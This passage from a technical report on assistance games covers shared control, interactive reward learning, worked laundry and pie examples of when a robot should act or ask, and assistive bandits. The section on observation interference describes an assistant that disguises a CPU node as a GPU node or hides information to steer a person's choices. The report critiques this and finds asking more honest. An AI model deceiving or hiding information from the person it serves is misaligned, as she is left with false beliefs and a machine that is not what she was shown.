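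Here Q is the cost of taking action a now and then continuing as well as possible with goal g known. This approximation, called hindsight optimisation, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear at the next step. Under that assumption, the robot gains nothing by moving the arm to find out what she wants.

They defend this as suitable for shared control because, if users provide input all the time, the robot gets information without having to seek it. A robot that deliberately gathered information would move the arm to wherever the user's inputs would differ most between goals. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people find it frustrating when a system treats them as an oracle.

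Their feeding experiment is a good test of the argument. The 22 participants in the analysis used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food. One comparison system waited until it was confident about the goal before helping, and gave no help 69% of the time. Javdani and colleagues' system started at once, turning the fork downwards and moving it towards all three bites. Participants succeeded more often with this system, finished faster and used the joystick less.

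The assumption of constant input was false. Many participants did little until the fork was near the food and then steered it to the bite they wanted. In an earlier grasping experiment, one participant never used one of the three directions of movement because the assistance always handled it. The missing input did little harm, because the robot had taken over the part of the motion that was the same for every goal, where input would have revealed almost nothing. The person still controlled the part that distinguished one bite from another, so the robot reached an informative position without seeking one.

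The robot's assistance worked less well when it had the position of a bite slightly wrong. It kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the participant tried to correct it. The robot could observe the participant's inputs throughout, but none of its possible goals matched what the participant intended.

Javdani and colleagues also tested a task in which a person tied ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped other boxes. The robot's help doesn't move the person's hand, so her movements remain evidence about which box she is going to. They note that in their model of this task the robot can't deliberately gather information, because its actions affect a different part of the world from hers.

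### A robot that chooses what the person responds to

The opposite approach is to put the robot's behaviour inside the likelihood and use it. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study repeated episodes in which the robot first commits to a policy π. The person sees this policy and responds to it. Because π determines how the world will react to her actions, choosing π amounts to designing an environment for her. For a noisily rational person, the model is

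P(h | s, π, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, h; π, θ))

where Q assumes that the robot follows π, so the model already accounts for the help.

In the main example, a person moves a cart through a maze whose doors the robot controls. Suppose her target is in one of two rooms at the end of a corridor. If the corridor is the only way through, she goes down it whichever room she wants. If the robot also opens a side door that shortens the route to one room, her first step shows which room she is heading for.

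Kleine Büning and colleagues study how much a well-chosen environment can reveal about a person's reward function. They first assume that she responds optimally and that the robot sees her whole policy afterwards, including what she would have done in states she never reached. A reward function is feasible if her policy is optimal for it in the environment she faced, which means that in every state her action is worth at least as much as each alternative. Each new environment adds inequalities of this kind and may rule out more reward functions.

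Some ambiguity always remains. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them never changes which behaviour is best. A reward function that values everything equally also fits any behaviour. The theorem about an ideal learning environment says when nothing else remains. It has two conditions:

- The person responds optimally to the robot's policy.
- The robot's policies can create any transition probabilities whatever for her.

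Then there is a robot policy for which one of her optimal responses identifies her reward function, up to the ambiguity just described.

To see how the proof works, suppose three rooms, A, B and C, are worth 0, 1 and 3 to the human. In each room she can shuffle, which sends her to one of the three rooms with equal probability, or gamble, with probabilities the robot sets. Shuffling is worth 4/3 on average.

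| She is in | Chances of A, B and C if she gambles | Worth of gambling | What her choice to shuffle shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/9, 6/9, 2/9 | 4/3 | 2A + C ≥ 3B |
| B | 5/9, 0, 4/9 | 4/3 | 2A + C ≤ 3B |
| C | 3/5, 2/5, 0 | 2/5 | 5C ≥ 4A + B |

If she shuffles in all three rooms, the first two results together give 3B = 2A + C, so room B's value lies one third of the way from A's to C's. The third result then shows that C is worth at least as much as A. Behaviour can reveal nothing more about her rewards.

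The robot had to know her rewards to set these chances, which limits the practical use of the theorem. Kleine Büning and colleagues instead use it to check a guess about her rewards. The robot builds the ideal environment for the guess and sees whether her response fits only that reward function. But in rooms A and B she is exactly indifferent, so she might gamble even when the guess is right, and the robot would then learn less. A real person would also make mistakes, most often when the options are this close. Few robots have anything like the required control over the world, since even a kitchen robot that can put out ingredients can't give bread a 2/9 chance of turning into soup.

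The robot only needs to know the reward function well enough to cooperate. The algorithm picks any reward function that is still feasible, follows the best policy for it, watches the human's response and repeats. Its average regret provably falls to zero if every guess that would lead to bad cooperation can be exposed by at least one of her optimal responses, and if she breaks ties at random. The robot doesn't need to set aside episodes for experiments, because it gets varied evidence as its guesses change.

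The experiments used simulated people in a 7 × 7 maze and in randomly generated environments. In the maze, the robot could unlock two doors at each step but did not know where the three rewards were. A comparison learner repeatedly watched the person respond to one randomly chosen robot policy. Its estimate improved with more observations, but much less than when the robot changed its policy between episodes. This also held for a noisily rational person with β = 10, when the robot saw only the path she took.

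These results are good evidence that observing the human in new circumstances can reveal more than observing her again in the same ones. They depend on her knowing the robot's policy in advance and planning around it. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave to future work the case where she sees only the robot's actions.

### Hiding something to find out what she wants

A robot can also change what a person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game to cases where the person and the robot may each see only part of the state of the world. Under its definition, a robot's action interferes with observations if another available action would have given the person a more informative signal while having the same effect on the world and the reward.

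In one example, a person chooses between two computers, called nodes, for a job. Each node uses either ordinary processors (CPUs) or graphics processors (GPUs), and the CPUs come from either Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about whether a node uses GPUs or CPUs, and a little about whether the CPUs are from Intel or AMD. The assistant knows neither preference, and it will later have to choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her.

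This time, both available nodes are CPU nodes, one Intel and one AMD. If she sees this, she picks her favourite brand, and the assistant doesn't learn whether she prefers GPUs, which it will need to know later. But if the assistant makes one of the nodes look like a GPU node, her choice shows whether she prefers GPUs.

In Emmons and colleagues' version, her favourite is worth 1 now and the right type of node is worth 10 later. The table adds the assumption that the assistant initially considers each preference equally likely.

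| What they do | Expected reward now | Expected reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows the truth and she picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant disguises one node | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The assistant shows the truth and she uses her choice as a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She tells the assistant which type she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The disguise loses 0.5, because she can no longer pick by brand, but gains 5 later. The disguise would not be worthwhile if the later decision were worth less than 1.

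The last two rows show how the incentive to interfere disappears. If the human plays optimally, she can use a code to tell the assistant which she prefers, for example by taking the first node for GPUs and the second for CPUs. The assistant then has no need to interfere. Emmons and colleagues prove that a solution without interference exists in every game where the assistant has no private information. They consider the code implausible, since she would have to ignore which node she likes better.

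The incentive also disappears if the two can exchange messages freely, even if she makes her own choices at face value. In this example, telling the assistant her preference is better than the disguise as long as doing so lowers her utility by less than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues reply that questions become a burden when the assistant has many decisions to make. That is fair when each decision depends on a different preference, but in their example the preference stays the same, so one answer would cover all the later decisions.

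They avoid calling this deception. A person who knows the assistant's policy can allow for a possible disguise, and they prove that her beliefs can still be accurate on average, although less certain. But an ordinary user who picks what looks like a GPU node probably doesn't know the policy, and she ends up with a computer that isn't what the screen showed. Even in this favourable example, asking her is more honest and earns more reward.

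### When less information leads to better choices

Human error can give the assistant another reason to withhold information, unrelated to learning the human's preferences. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, a person has to run a command with one of two options. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual page shows which option is better and by how much. A summary shows only which is better, so she values that option at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

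If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she picks the wrong option 27% of the time when she knows the difference is 1, but only about 2% of the time when she thinks it is 4. She earns 3.86 on average with the full page and 3.93 with the summary, so an assistant that relies on this model hides the manual.

The gain is under 2%, and it becomes a loss if she is erratic enough. It also depends entirely on the assumption that people make fewer mistakes when they believe more is at stake. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as more complicated and easier to misread, which is a plausible reason to prefer a summary, but their formula doesn't include the length or difficulty of the text.

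The assistant also has reason to interfere when it knows something the human doesn't. Suppose she sees a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on her machine. If it can't send her a message, it can hide the versions that won't work, and she can then pick any version left on the list. If she knows the rule for hiding them, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, although individual actions may still do so.

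Their experiment measures the tradeoff in this last kind of case. Each of five products has two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some of them. The reward is the sum of both qualities of the product she picks. Before she chooses, the assistant can hide the products with the lowest expected second quality. She then chooses among the rest by their first quality, with some randomness.

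They simulated 30,000 games for each setting. With two second qualities visible to the assistant, the expected rewards at the extremes of human rationality can also be calculated exactly:

| Products hidden | Person who picks at random | Person who always picks the best first quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

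For a person who picks at random, the assistant should hide four products and so make the choice for her. For a careful person, it should hide only one, because hiding more would remove too many of the products that she can judge better than it can. Between these extremes, the simulations show that the assistant should hide fewer products as the person chooses more carefully. They also show that an assistant with no private information should hide nothing, and that the best number to hide grows as the assistant sees more of the second qualities.

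The experiment tests only how an assistant passes on what it knows. Emmons and colleagues leave to future work experiments in which the assistant has to find out what the person wants. This limit matters for the top-scoring strategy with a careless person, which hides four products and leaves her only one to pick. The assistant would learn nothing from her choice about what she saw in the other four.

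## When to act and when to stand back: calculating the tradeoff

To help a person, a robot must make some choices for her, but if it makes all of them, it stops learning what she wants. The right mix depends on how sure the robot already is of what she wants, how often the same choice will come up again, and how well she manages alone. In a small enough problem, a single inequality determines whether the robot should act or leave the choice to her.

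### A rule for two tasks

The following example is original to this report. A person wants her laundry either folded or hung up, always the same way, and there are T loads to do. The robot thinks she wants it folded with probability p, which is at least 1/2. It can do each load itself or let her do it. If it does a load the way she wants, it earns 1, and otherwise 0. It never finds out which, because she puts up with whatever she gets. If she does the load, she does it correctly but more slowly, so it earns h (here a number below 1, not an action). The robot then sees what she did and knows her preference from then on.

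A robot that folds every load expects to earn pT. A robot that stands back for the first load and then copies her earns h + (T − 1). Standing back is better when h + (T − 1) > pT, or equivalently when

(T − 1)(1 − p) > p − h

The left side is the value of the information. On each of the remaining T − 1 loads, the robot avoids a mistake it would have made with probability 1 − p. The right side is the reward the robot expected from doing the first load itself, minus the reward when the human does it. If h is larger than p, this difference is negative and the robot should stand back even when there is only one load.

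With h = 0.5, a robot that is 60% sure should stand back if T is above 1.25, so two loads are enough. At 95% it needs more than 10 loads, and at 99% more than 50. Adding 1 − p to both sides shows why the numbers climb so quickly:

T(1 − p) > 1 − h

The robot should stand back once if it would otherwise expect to spoil more than 1 − h loads. Each time its doubt halves, it takes twice as many future loads to justify standing back once.

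If standing back is worthwhile, the robot should do it at once, because every load it does first carries the same risk of a mistake. The exception is when loads differ in importance. Suppose the first load is worth 1, the second is tea towels worth 0.2, and the robot is 95% sure. Letting her do the first load means an expected loss of 0.5. Folding the first load and letting her do the tea towels means an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, so the robot should wait and learn from her on the towels.

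The robot rarely knows T in advance. If another load follows each one with probability γ, the expected number of loads is 1/(1 − γ), which replaces T in the rule. A robot that is 95% sure should then stand back only if γ is above 0.9. The discount factor in the formal game has the same effect, so a robot that discounts the future heavily will take over too early for a person who doesn't.

Mistakes may also do harm. If doing a load the wrong way earns −d instead of 0, each mistake reduces the reward by 1 + d, and the required number of loads falls by a factor of 1 + d. With d = 9, a robot that is 99% sure needs more than 5 loads instead of more than 50. The rule therefore sets no single level of confidence at which a robot may take over.

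The calculation also relies on p being accurate. Suppose there are 30 loads and the robot is 99% sure when it should be only 95% sure. It acts at once and spoils 1.5 loads on average, 1 more than the 0.5 it would have lost by standing back. If it is 95% sure when it should be 99% sure, it stands back and loses 0.5, only 0.2 more than the 0.3 it would have lost by acting. Overconfidence is worse here because one unnecessary round of standing back loses at most 1 − h, while the loss from a wrong guess that the robot never checks grows with every load.

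The assumption that the robot sees no reward matters most of all. If the laundry robot could see the reward, as the assistant can in the repeated games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, folding the first load would reveal her preference just as well as watching her, and standing back would pay only if h were larger than p. Trial and error works less well with more possibilities, because the assistant sees the reward only for the actions the two of them took. With four equally likely ways of doing the laundry, a robot that tries them one after another spoils 1.5 loads on average before it finds the right one. Watching her once costs 0.5. (If her preference can also change, one look is not enough.)

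### When she makes mistakes

One look was enough for the laundry robot because she never made a mistake. Suppose instead that she does a load the way she really wants with probability q, and that h is still 0.5 on average. The robot thinks she wants folding and sees her hang a load up. By Bayes' rule,

P(folding | hung up) = p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q)

This is below one half only if q is larger than p. If the robot is more confident in its guess than she is reliable, it will go on folding whatever she does with this load, and a single observation is worth nothing to it. If q is larger than p, the robot does best to copy her. Its accuracy rises from p to q, and standing back once pays when

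(T − 1)(q − p) > p − h

When the robot is 80% sure, the threshold is 2.5 loads if the person never errs and 4 loads if the person is right 90% of the time.

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.9, a contrary choice has value only if a second one follows it. If she hangs up one load, the robot's belief in folding falls from 0.95 to 0.68, so it keeps folding. If she hangs up the next load as well, the belief falls to 0.19 and the robot switches to hanging.

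The robot will see two contrary choices in a row only 5% of the time, but the possibility of seeing them raises the accuracy of its later choices from 95% to 98.1%. Whether this makes watching worthwhile depends on how the robot collects the evidence. If it always hands over two loads, watching is worthwhile only when there are more than 31 loads in total. If it hands over the second load only when she hangs up the first, which happens 14% of the time, watching is worthwhile with more than 17. If it can keep watching for as long as the evidence justifies it, it should start when there are at least 16 loads, compared with 11 if she never made mistakes.

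A robot that calculates the value of only one observation at a time would never start watching. Before every load, however many lay ahead, it would calculate that the next observation can't change its decision, so it would fold the load itself. Out of a thousand loads it would spoil 50 on average, whereas a robot that watches for as long as the evidence justifies would lose only about 2 loads' worth of reward. To see the value of the first observation, a robot has to plan what it would do after the second.

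These figures assume her mistakes are independent. If she hung up both loads because the laundry basket was broken, the second observation adds little to the first, and the robot should not switch.

### Asking instead of watching

Now let the robot ask which way she wants the laundry. The question costs c, in the same units as the reward, and covers the time and annoyance of being interrupted. It doesn't use up a load, and her answer reveals her preference. A robot that asks at the start earns T − c, compared with T − 1 + h if it stands back for one load. Asking is better whenever

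c < 1 − h

This condition does not depend on p or T, because both methods give the robot the same knowledge and differ only in the loss they incur. Learning is better than guessing only when T(1 − p) exceeds the smaller of the two losses. The table gives the number of loads above which each method beats guessing, with h = 0.5 and c = 0.1.

| Robot's confidence | Standing back pays above | Asking pays above |
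|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.25 loads | 0.25 loads |
| 0.95 | 10 loads | 2 loads |
| 0.99 | 50 loads | 10 loads |

If the robot can easily ask the human a question, it should therefore do so where it would otherwise stand back to learn from the human's actions, and in many cases where it should otherwise guess.

In this calculation, leaving a task to the human is valuable because the robot learns from her actions, and the labour itself adds nothing. If she enjoys hanging up laundry, that enjoyment belongs in the reward and raises h. If she doesn't, and a short question would give the robot the same information, it should ask and then do the laundry.

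When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the assistance game, they already considered that the robot might ask questions, such as what the button with the puffy steam symbol is for while a person shows it how to make coffee. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) argue against relying on demonstrations, which take considerable effort and may contain more information than the robot needs. People also often have to provide demonstrations before training begins, when they know least about what would help, but the robot can ask questions later, once it knows what information it lacks.

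*ADAPT* (2025) applies this reasoning to household assistants. A person who asks for an omelette may want it made with olive oil instead of butter, and spelling out every such detail in advance would be tedious. The paper proposes that the assistant plan the task itself and ask about the preferences that the request leaves open. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes BALI, a system that explicitly weighs its uncertainty about the person's goal against c, the cost of interrupting her, and asks only when the uncertainty justifies it. BALI also uses her actions as evidence of her goal, so it isn't limited to only watching or only asking.

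Combining asking with watching makes sense because people's answers may be less reliable than their actions. Suppose the laundry robot is 60% sure of what a person prefers, watching her do one load reveals her preference perfectly, and her answers are right 90% of the time, with repeated questions getting the same answer. Even if asking is free, watching her once is better when there are more than five loads. Asking instead of watching saves the equivalent of half a load done wrong, but the robot then does 10% of all loads wrong on average. Asking can fully replace watching only if the person can put what she wants into words.

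Advice is another way to lower the price of information. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, the assistant recommends actions and the person decides. She can't describe her reward function, and she has biases that she isn't aware of, so the assistant has to infer both as it goes along. Advising her produced more reward than methods in which the assistant acted in her place. In terms of the laundry rule, good advice raises h while leaving the choice, and so the evidence, with her. If advice raised h from 0.5 to 0.8, a robot that is 95% sure would need more than 4 loads to justify standing back instead of more than 10. But combining advice with automation did better still, at the cost of some safety guarantees. This is what the rule predicts for choices about which the assistant is already sure enough. (An assistant can also propose an action and give her a veto, which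 changes what her silence means.)

### Planning over beliefs

The laundry rule is a special case of a general method. Since the robot's belief contains everything useful from the past, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved, the robot can treat its belief as part of the state and plan how it will change. In the laundry example, let V(n, p) be the highest reward it can expect with n loads left and a belief of p. Then V(n, p) is the largest of three numbers:

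do the load: m + V(n − 1, p)

stand back: h + the average of V(n − 1, p′)

ask: n − c

Here m is the larger of p and 1 − p, because the robot does whichever task is more likely to be right. The second line averages over the actions she might take, weighted by their probabilities, and p′ is the robot's belief after seeing her action. The value is 0 when no loads are left, so the robot can work backwards from the last load.

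In the first line the belief stays at p, because doing the load teaches the robot nothing. In the second line it splits into several possible beliefs. The robot gains from the split only if it would act differently after some of them, which is why a single observation had no value in the noisy example until the calculation included a second one. For any assistance game with a fixed human policy, the same equation reads

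V(s, b) = max over r of { average reward of r + γ × the average of V(s′, b′) }

where b is the belief over θ, s is the state of the world, and s′ and b′ are what they become after the robot acts and observes the result. A robot that maximises this stands back or asks whenever the improvement in later decisions is worth the cost.

The robot's belief about laundry is a single number, but with a hundred possible goals its belief would be a list of a hundred probabilities, and it would have to compute the value of every such list it might reach. Lazarski and Fisac consider this too slow to do while the robot is working, even with the much faster method of Malik and colleagues.

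### A shortcut that never pays for information

A common shortcut, QMDP, works like the hindsight optimisation in Javdani and colleagues' shared-control robot. The robot picks the action with the best average value over the possible goals, as though its uncertainty would disappear after one step whatever it did. It can then plan for each goal separately, as an ordinary problem with nothing hidden.

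With that assumption, information can't be worth anything. If two actions earn the same reward and have the same effect on the world, QMDP gives them the same score, even if one of them reveals the person's goal and the other reveals nothing. In the laundry example it scores the options as

fold the load: p + (T − 1)

stand back: h + (T − 1)

The term T − 1 appears in both because the robot expects to do every later load correctly in either case, so it compares only p with h. With p = 0.6, h = 0.5 and a thousand loads, a robot using QMDP folds the first load, learns nothing, and repeats the same optimistic calculation before each later load. It ends up with about 600, whereas standing back once would have earned 999.5.

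QMDP also misjudges the value of asking questions. It scores a question at T − c and a silent pause of the same length at T, because it assumes the pause alone will remove the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is allowed to pause will therefore do so repeatedly and never ask. If it isn't allowed to pause, it may ask a question to delay acting, but QMDP would score that question just as highly if its answer told the robot nothing.

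Lazarski and Fisac call the assumption optimistic and rarely accurate for typical problems with hidden information. They use a version of it anyway because it is exactly right in their class of games, where the person's first move can reveal her goal without hurting the task. A planner that never gives up task progress to gain information therefore loses nothing in these games. Javdani and colleagues' robot also did well with a similar shortcut, because the person kept control of the movements that showed what she wanted. The shortcut is reasonable when evidence arrives regardless of what the robot does, but bad when the robot has to give something up to get it.

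Adding a fixed bonus for each bit the robot expects to learn makes it seek information, but not always the information it needs. If it is 60% sure of her preference with two loads to go, learning her preference would provide 0.97 bits and save 0.8 loads on average. If it is 99% sure with 200 loads to go, learning her preference would provide only 0.08 bits but save two loads on average. The bonus would be about twelve times as large in the first case, even though the information would save fewer loads.

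### Do the common work first

The laundry robot has to do a whole load or leave a whole load to her. Most real tasks can be divided, which often gives the robot a better option than either. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but she is at the office and the robot can't reach her. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot makes the crust, waits until she comes home, asks which filling she wants and finishes the pie.

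If the three fillings are equally likely, a robot that bakes a whole pie before Alice gets home makes the right one a third of the time. A robot that waits for her answer before starting makes the right pie, but she has to wait for the crust too. Making the crust before she gets home and adding the filling after she answers avoids both losses. A QMDP robot would also make the crust first, since the crust is useful for every θ. It would then wait for its uncertainty to go away, even with Alice in the kitchen to ask.

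Shah and colleagues use the example to argue against reward learning, their name for a design that splits the assistant into two modules. The first module learns what the person wants and passes its estimate to the second, which acts on it. The estimate can express uncertainty as a full probability distribution, but the second module still can't plan to ask questions, because only the first can ask them. In an assistance game, a single policy chooses both questions and physical actions, so a plan can include asking Alice about the filling between two baking steps.

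In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah says that having the two modules take turns, with ten steps of learning followed by ten steps of acting, for example, does not solve the problem, because the modules still don't share their plans. He also says that assistance games and reward learning are equivalent if all the communication has to happen before any of the work. The advantage of an assistance game comes entirely from the robot being able to work before the communication is finished.

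The laundry example shows how large that advantage can be. Suppose 80% of the value of a load comes from washing and drying, which she needs either way, and 20% from folding or hanging. The robot is 95% sure and h is 0.5. If it can only hand over whole loads, standing back loses 0.5 as before. But knowing her preference now affects only a fifth of each load's value, so standing back is worthwhile only over more than 50 loads, instead of 10. If the robot washes and dries the first load itself and leaves her only the last part, standing back loses 0.1, and the threshold returns to 10 loads. This calculation assumes that the values of the parts add up and that her choice in the last part is as revealing as before. Dividing the work is therefore the best answer to the tradeoff wherever a task has a large common part, because the robot can help more and still learn early.

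A robot that plans its questions together with its actions can also tell which questions to leave out. Shah imagines a household robot determined to learn everything about its owner's reward function. It sensibly asks when she likes to have dinner, but then asks what colour she would paint her house and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All three answers are information about θ, but the last is very unlikely to affect anything the robot does, so it can wait to ask until aliens are on their way. In the laundry rule, T is then the expected number of times the preference will matter. T is close to zero for the Martian question, so even a robot with no idea of the answer shouldn't ask it now.

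The third benefit is that the robot can learn from what the person does while it is already helping. In Shah's example, the robot has little idea of the person's plans at first, so it starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which she will want whatever else she is doing. When it sees her collecting ingredients for a pie, it gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. The robot can therefore help with this pie, whereas a reward-learning system could watch her bake from start to finish and help the next time.

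The pie robot can't learn anything until Alice comes home. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies this kind of situation in general, under the name of delayed specification. The agent learns the true reward function at time t and has no way of finding out more before then. Until t, it has no choice to make between acting and learning, because the information will come at the same moment whatever it does. It still has to choose how to act in the meantime, and the best plan maximises

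average reward before t + γᵗ × Σ P(θ) × V(sₜ; θ)

Here sₜ is the agent's state at time t, and V(sₜ; θ) is the best it can do from there once it knows θ. The second term rewards the agent for keeping many possible goals within reach. A finished crust scores well on this term because it brings all three pies closer, while a finished cherry pie scores badly because it has used up the crust. The first term counts the reward the agent misses while it waits, so the sum also shows when keeping options open goes too far. If Alice were due home in a month, for example, the robot should bake something rather than keep waiting.

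Shah says the paper's idea was not new and credits the models of Fern and colleagues and of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The paper was meant to explain why those models are attractive. It describes what an optimal assistant would do but leaves aside how to build one, and exact planning takes far too much computation for any realistic list of reward functions. Shah thought that developing algorithms for this was possible but had no plans to do it himself.

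The kitchen examples have two further limits. Like Fern and colleagues' model, this one takes Alice's behaviour as given, so it leaves out teaching. The robot also has to know enough about pies and Alice's likely wishes to recognise which work they have in common. A robot that considers only apple, blueberry and cherry will make a sweet crust with complete confidence, and if Alice wanted a quiche, it will have ruled out an option it didn't know about.

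## Assisting a person who is still learning what she wants

In the previous sections the person knew what she wanted, even if she sometimes acted on it badly. But people learn many of their preferences from experience. Someone rearranging her desk, for example, has to work at each layout to find out which suits her. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help such a person. Her early choices are weak evidence of what she will end up wanting, and the robot's actions affect what she finds out.

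### A bandit with two players

A multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is a repeated choice between options whose average rewards are unknown at the start. Suppose a person chooses one of four teas each morning. She either enjoys the cup (worth 1) or doesn't (worth 0), and her probability of enjoying each tea is fixed. She learns little from one cup, so she has to divide her mornings between trying teas and drinking the one she has liked best so far.

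Regret is the total she can expect to lose by not drinking the best tea every time. If the best tea pleases her 80% of the time and another pleases her 50% of the time, each cup of the second tea adds 0.3 to her regret, whether or not she enjoys that cup.

In the assistive bandit, a robot brews the tea. Each round has three steps:

1. She asks for a tea, based on the cups she has had.
2. The robot, which remembers all her requests and everything it has brewed, makes that tea or a different one.
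3. She drinks it, and only she learns whether she enjoyed it.

The reward parameter θ is now the list of four probabilities, and neither player knows it. The robot learns about the rewards only from her requests, so the problem is at least as hard as an ordinary bandit. In an ordinary bandit, every strategy has regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for some values of θ.

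A person who already knows her favourite is much easier to help. Suppose she asks for the best tea 70% of the time and carelessly asks for each of the other three 10% of the time. A robot that always brews her most frequent request will soon settle on the best tea. If the other teas please her half the time, Chan and colleagues prove a bound that limits the team's average total regret to 3.3, however long they continue. Without the robot, she would keep losing 0.09 per round and pass that total after 37 rounds.

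### Copying her favourite can lock in a mistake

The same robot can fail badly with a learner. Suppose she knows that black tea pleases her half the time but has never had green tea, which would please her 80% of the time. She is a greedy learner, meaning she always asks for the tea with the best average so far.

She tries green tea on the first morning and, with a probability of 20%, dislikes it. Its average is now 0, so she asks for black tea the next day. The robot has now seen one request for each tea, breaks the tie in favour of the latest, and brews black. From then on she always asks for black and gets it, so she learns nothing more about green tea and the team loses 0.3 per round. Chan and colleagues prove that a greedy learner and a robot that copies her most frequent choice can get stuck this way, so their average regret per round never falls to zero.

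She would have made this mistake without the robot, but the robot can also prevent her from correcting it. Without the robot, if she tried green tea one morning in ten out of curiosity, she would eventually discover that she likes it. The robot treats these rare requests as slips and brews black tea instead. Filtering out unusual choices therefore helps people who know what they want but stops others from experimenting.

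The robot can solve this problem by making her try every tea. In the proof by Chan and colleagues, it brews each tea on a fixed schedule that becomes sparser over time but never stops. On all other mornings it brews the tea she has requested most often. Her average reward from each tea then approaches its true value, her requests come to favour the best tea, and the scheduled tastings take up a shrinking share of the mornings. Average regret therefore approaches zero. The proof requires only that she ask most often for the tea with the best average so far.

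This guarantee holds only in the long run. If she asked for black tea on the first 100 mornings, this robot would need about 100 requests for green tea before it switched to green tea.

### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

Win-stay-lose-shift is a crude strategy for a bandit problem. She asks for the same tea again after a good cup and switches to a different one at random after a bad cup. On her own, she never settles on one tea. If one tea pleases her 80% of the time and another pleases her 50% of the time, in the long run she drinks the worse one on two mornings out of seven.

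With the right robot, however, this strategy lets the team match the lowest regret possible in an ordinary bandit. The robot knows she enjoyed the tea she just had if she asks for it again, and that she didn't if she asks for another. It therefore has the same information as a player who sees every reward, and it can follow the best bandit strategy. For example, if she gets one bad cup of a tea she has almost always enjoyed, she asks for a different tea, but the robot brews the same one again.

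The robot can learn from the person's requests even if she has no sensible strategy. Chan and colleagues point out that she could ask for one fixed option after every good result and another after every bad one. Her requests would be useless as instructions, but the robot could use them to work out whether each result was good or bad.

The result depends on her following her rule whatever the robot does. A real person might stop choosing carefully, as she might when the robot overrides her orders in the kitchen.

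### How much her choices have to reveal

These examples suggest that a person is easy to help if her choices reveal a lot, even if she would do badly alone. Chan and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the information that the robot needs:

I(j\*; h₁, …, hₜ) ≥ (1 − f(t)) × log N − 1

- j\* is the best option.
- h₁, …, hₜ are her suggestions up to round t.
- I is the mutual information between the two, in bits if the logarithm is to base 2.
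- N is the number of options, each equally likely to be the best at the start.
- f(t) is an upper limit on the probability that the robot picks an option other than the best one in round t.

The proof treats the robot's choice as a guess, based on her suggestions, about which option is best. It applies Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory that limits how reliable a guess can be when the evidence carries few bits.

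With four teas, log N is 2. A robot that picks the wrong tea at most 10% of the time needs at least 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits of information from all her suggestions together. With 16 teas, it needs at least 2.6 bits. The bound is loose because the proof replaces the uncertainty about whether the robot is right with its maximum of one bit. Using the exact value raises the requirement for four teas from 0.8 to 1.37 bits. With only two teas, the simplified bound is never above zero, so it doesn't require her suggestions to provide any information.

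Her suggestions can only convey what she has learned, so the same minimum applies to how much information they carry about her own experience. The robot therefore has another reason to explore. If it always brews its current best guess, she may never taste the other teas often enough to give useful suggestions about them. Chan and colleagues conclude that such a robot can't achieve logarithmic regret.

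### Simulated learners, and robots built for the wrong one

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas in simulated games with four options and 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of either 1 or 0, with the probability of a 1 drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They trained the robot, a neural network with a memory of the game so far, separately for each human strategy. It could use the rewards during training, but during play it saw only the human's suggestions and its own choices.

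The best unassisted strategy was the Gittins index, which is optimal for an endless game in which later rewards count for less. It had an average regret of 3.2. Win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of about 7.2 alone and about 3.5 with the robot. In theory the team can do as well as the best possible player, so the remaining gap comes from imperfect training. The robot's help raised the Gittins strategy's regret to about 3.9, so it did worse with the robot than win-stay-lose-shift did.

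The researchers also measured the mutual information between the best option and a strategy's first five suggestions. Across several versions of the strategies, the team tended to lose less when the suggestions revealed more about the best option (the correlation between mutual information and assisted regret was −0.82). Strategies with less randomness were generally easier to help. This supports the theory, but a correlation across a small set of artificial strategies can't show how well the measure would predict success with real people.

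All of this assumes that the robot knows how the person learns. The table shows how much reward the robot added or removed over 50 rounds when it was trained for the person's actual learning strategy and for two others.

| How the person learns | Robot trained for her strategy | Robot trained for a mostly greedy learner | Robot trained for someone who already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy, 10% random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
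| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

In Thompson sampling, she picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given her experience. The upper-credible-limit strategy adds a bonus for options she is unsure about, plus some noise. It comes from *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2013), which studied how people recruited online played bandit games.

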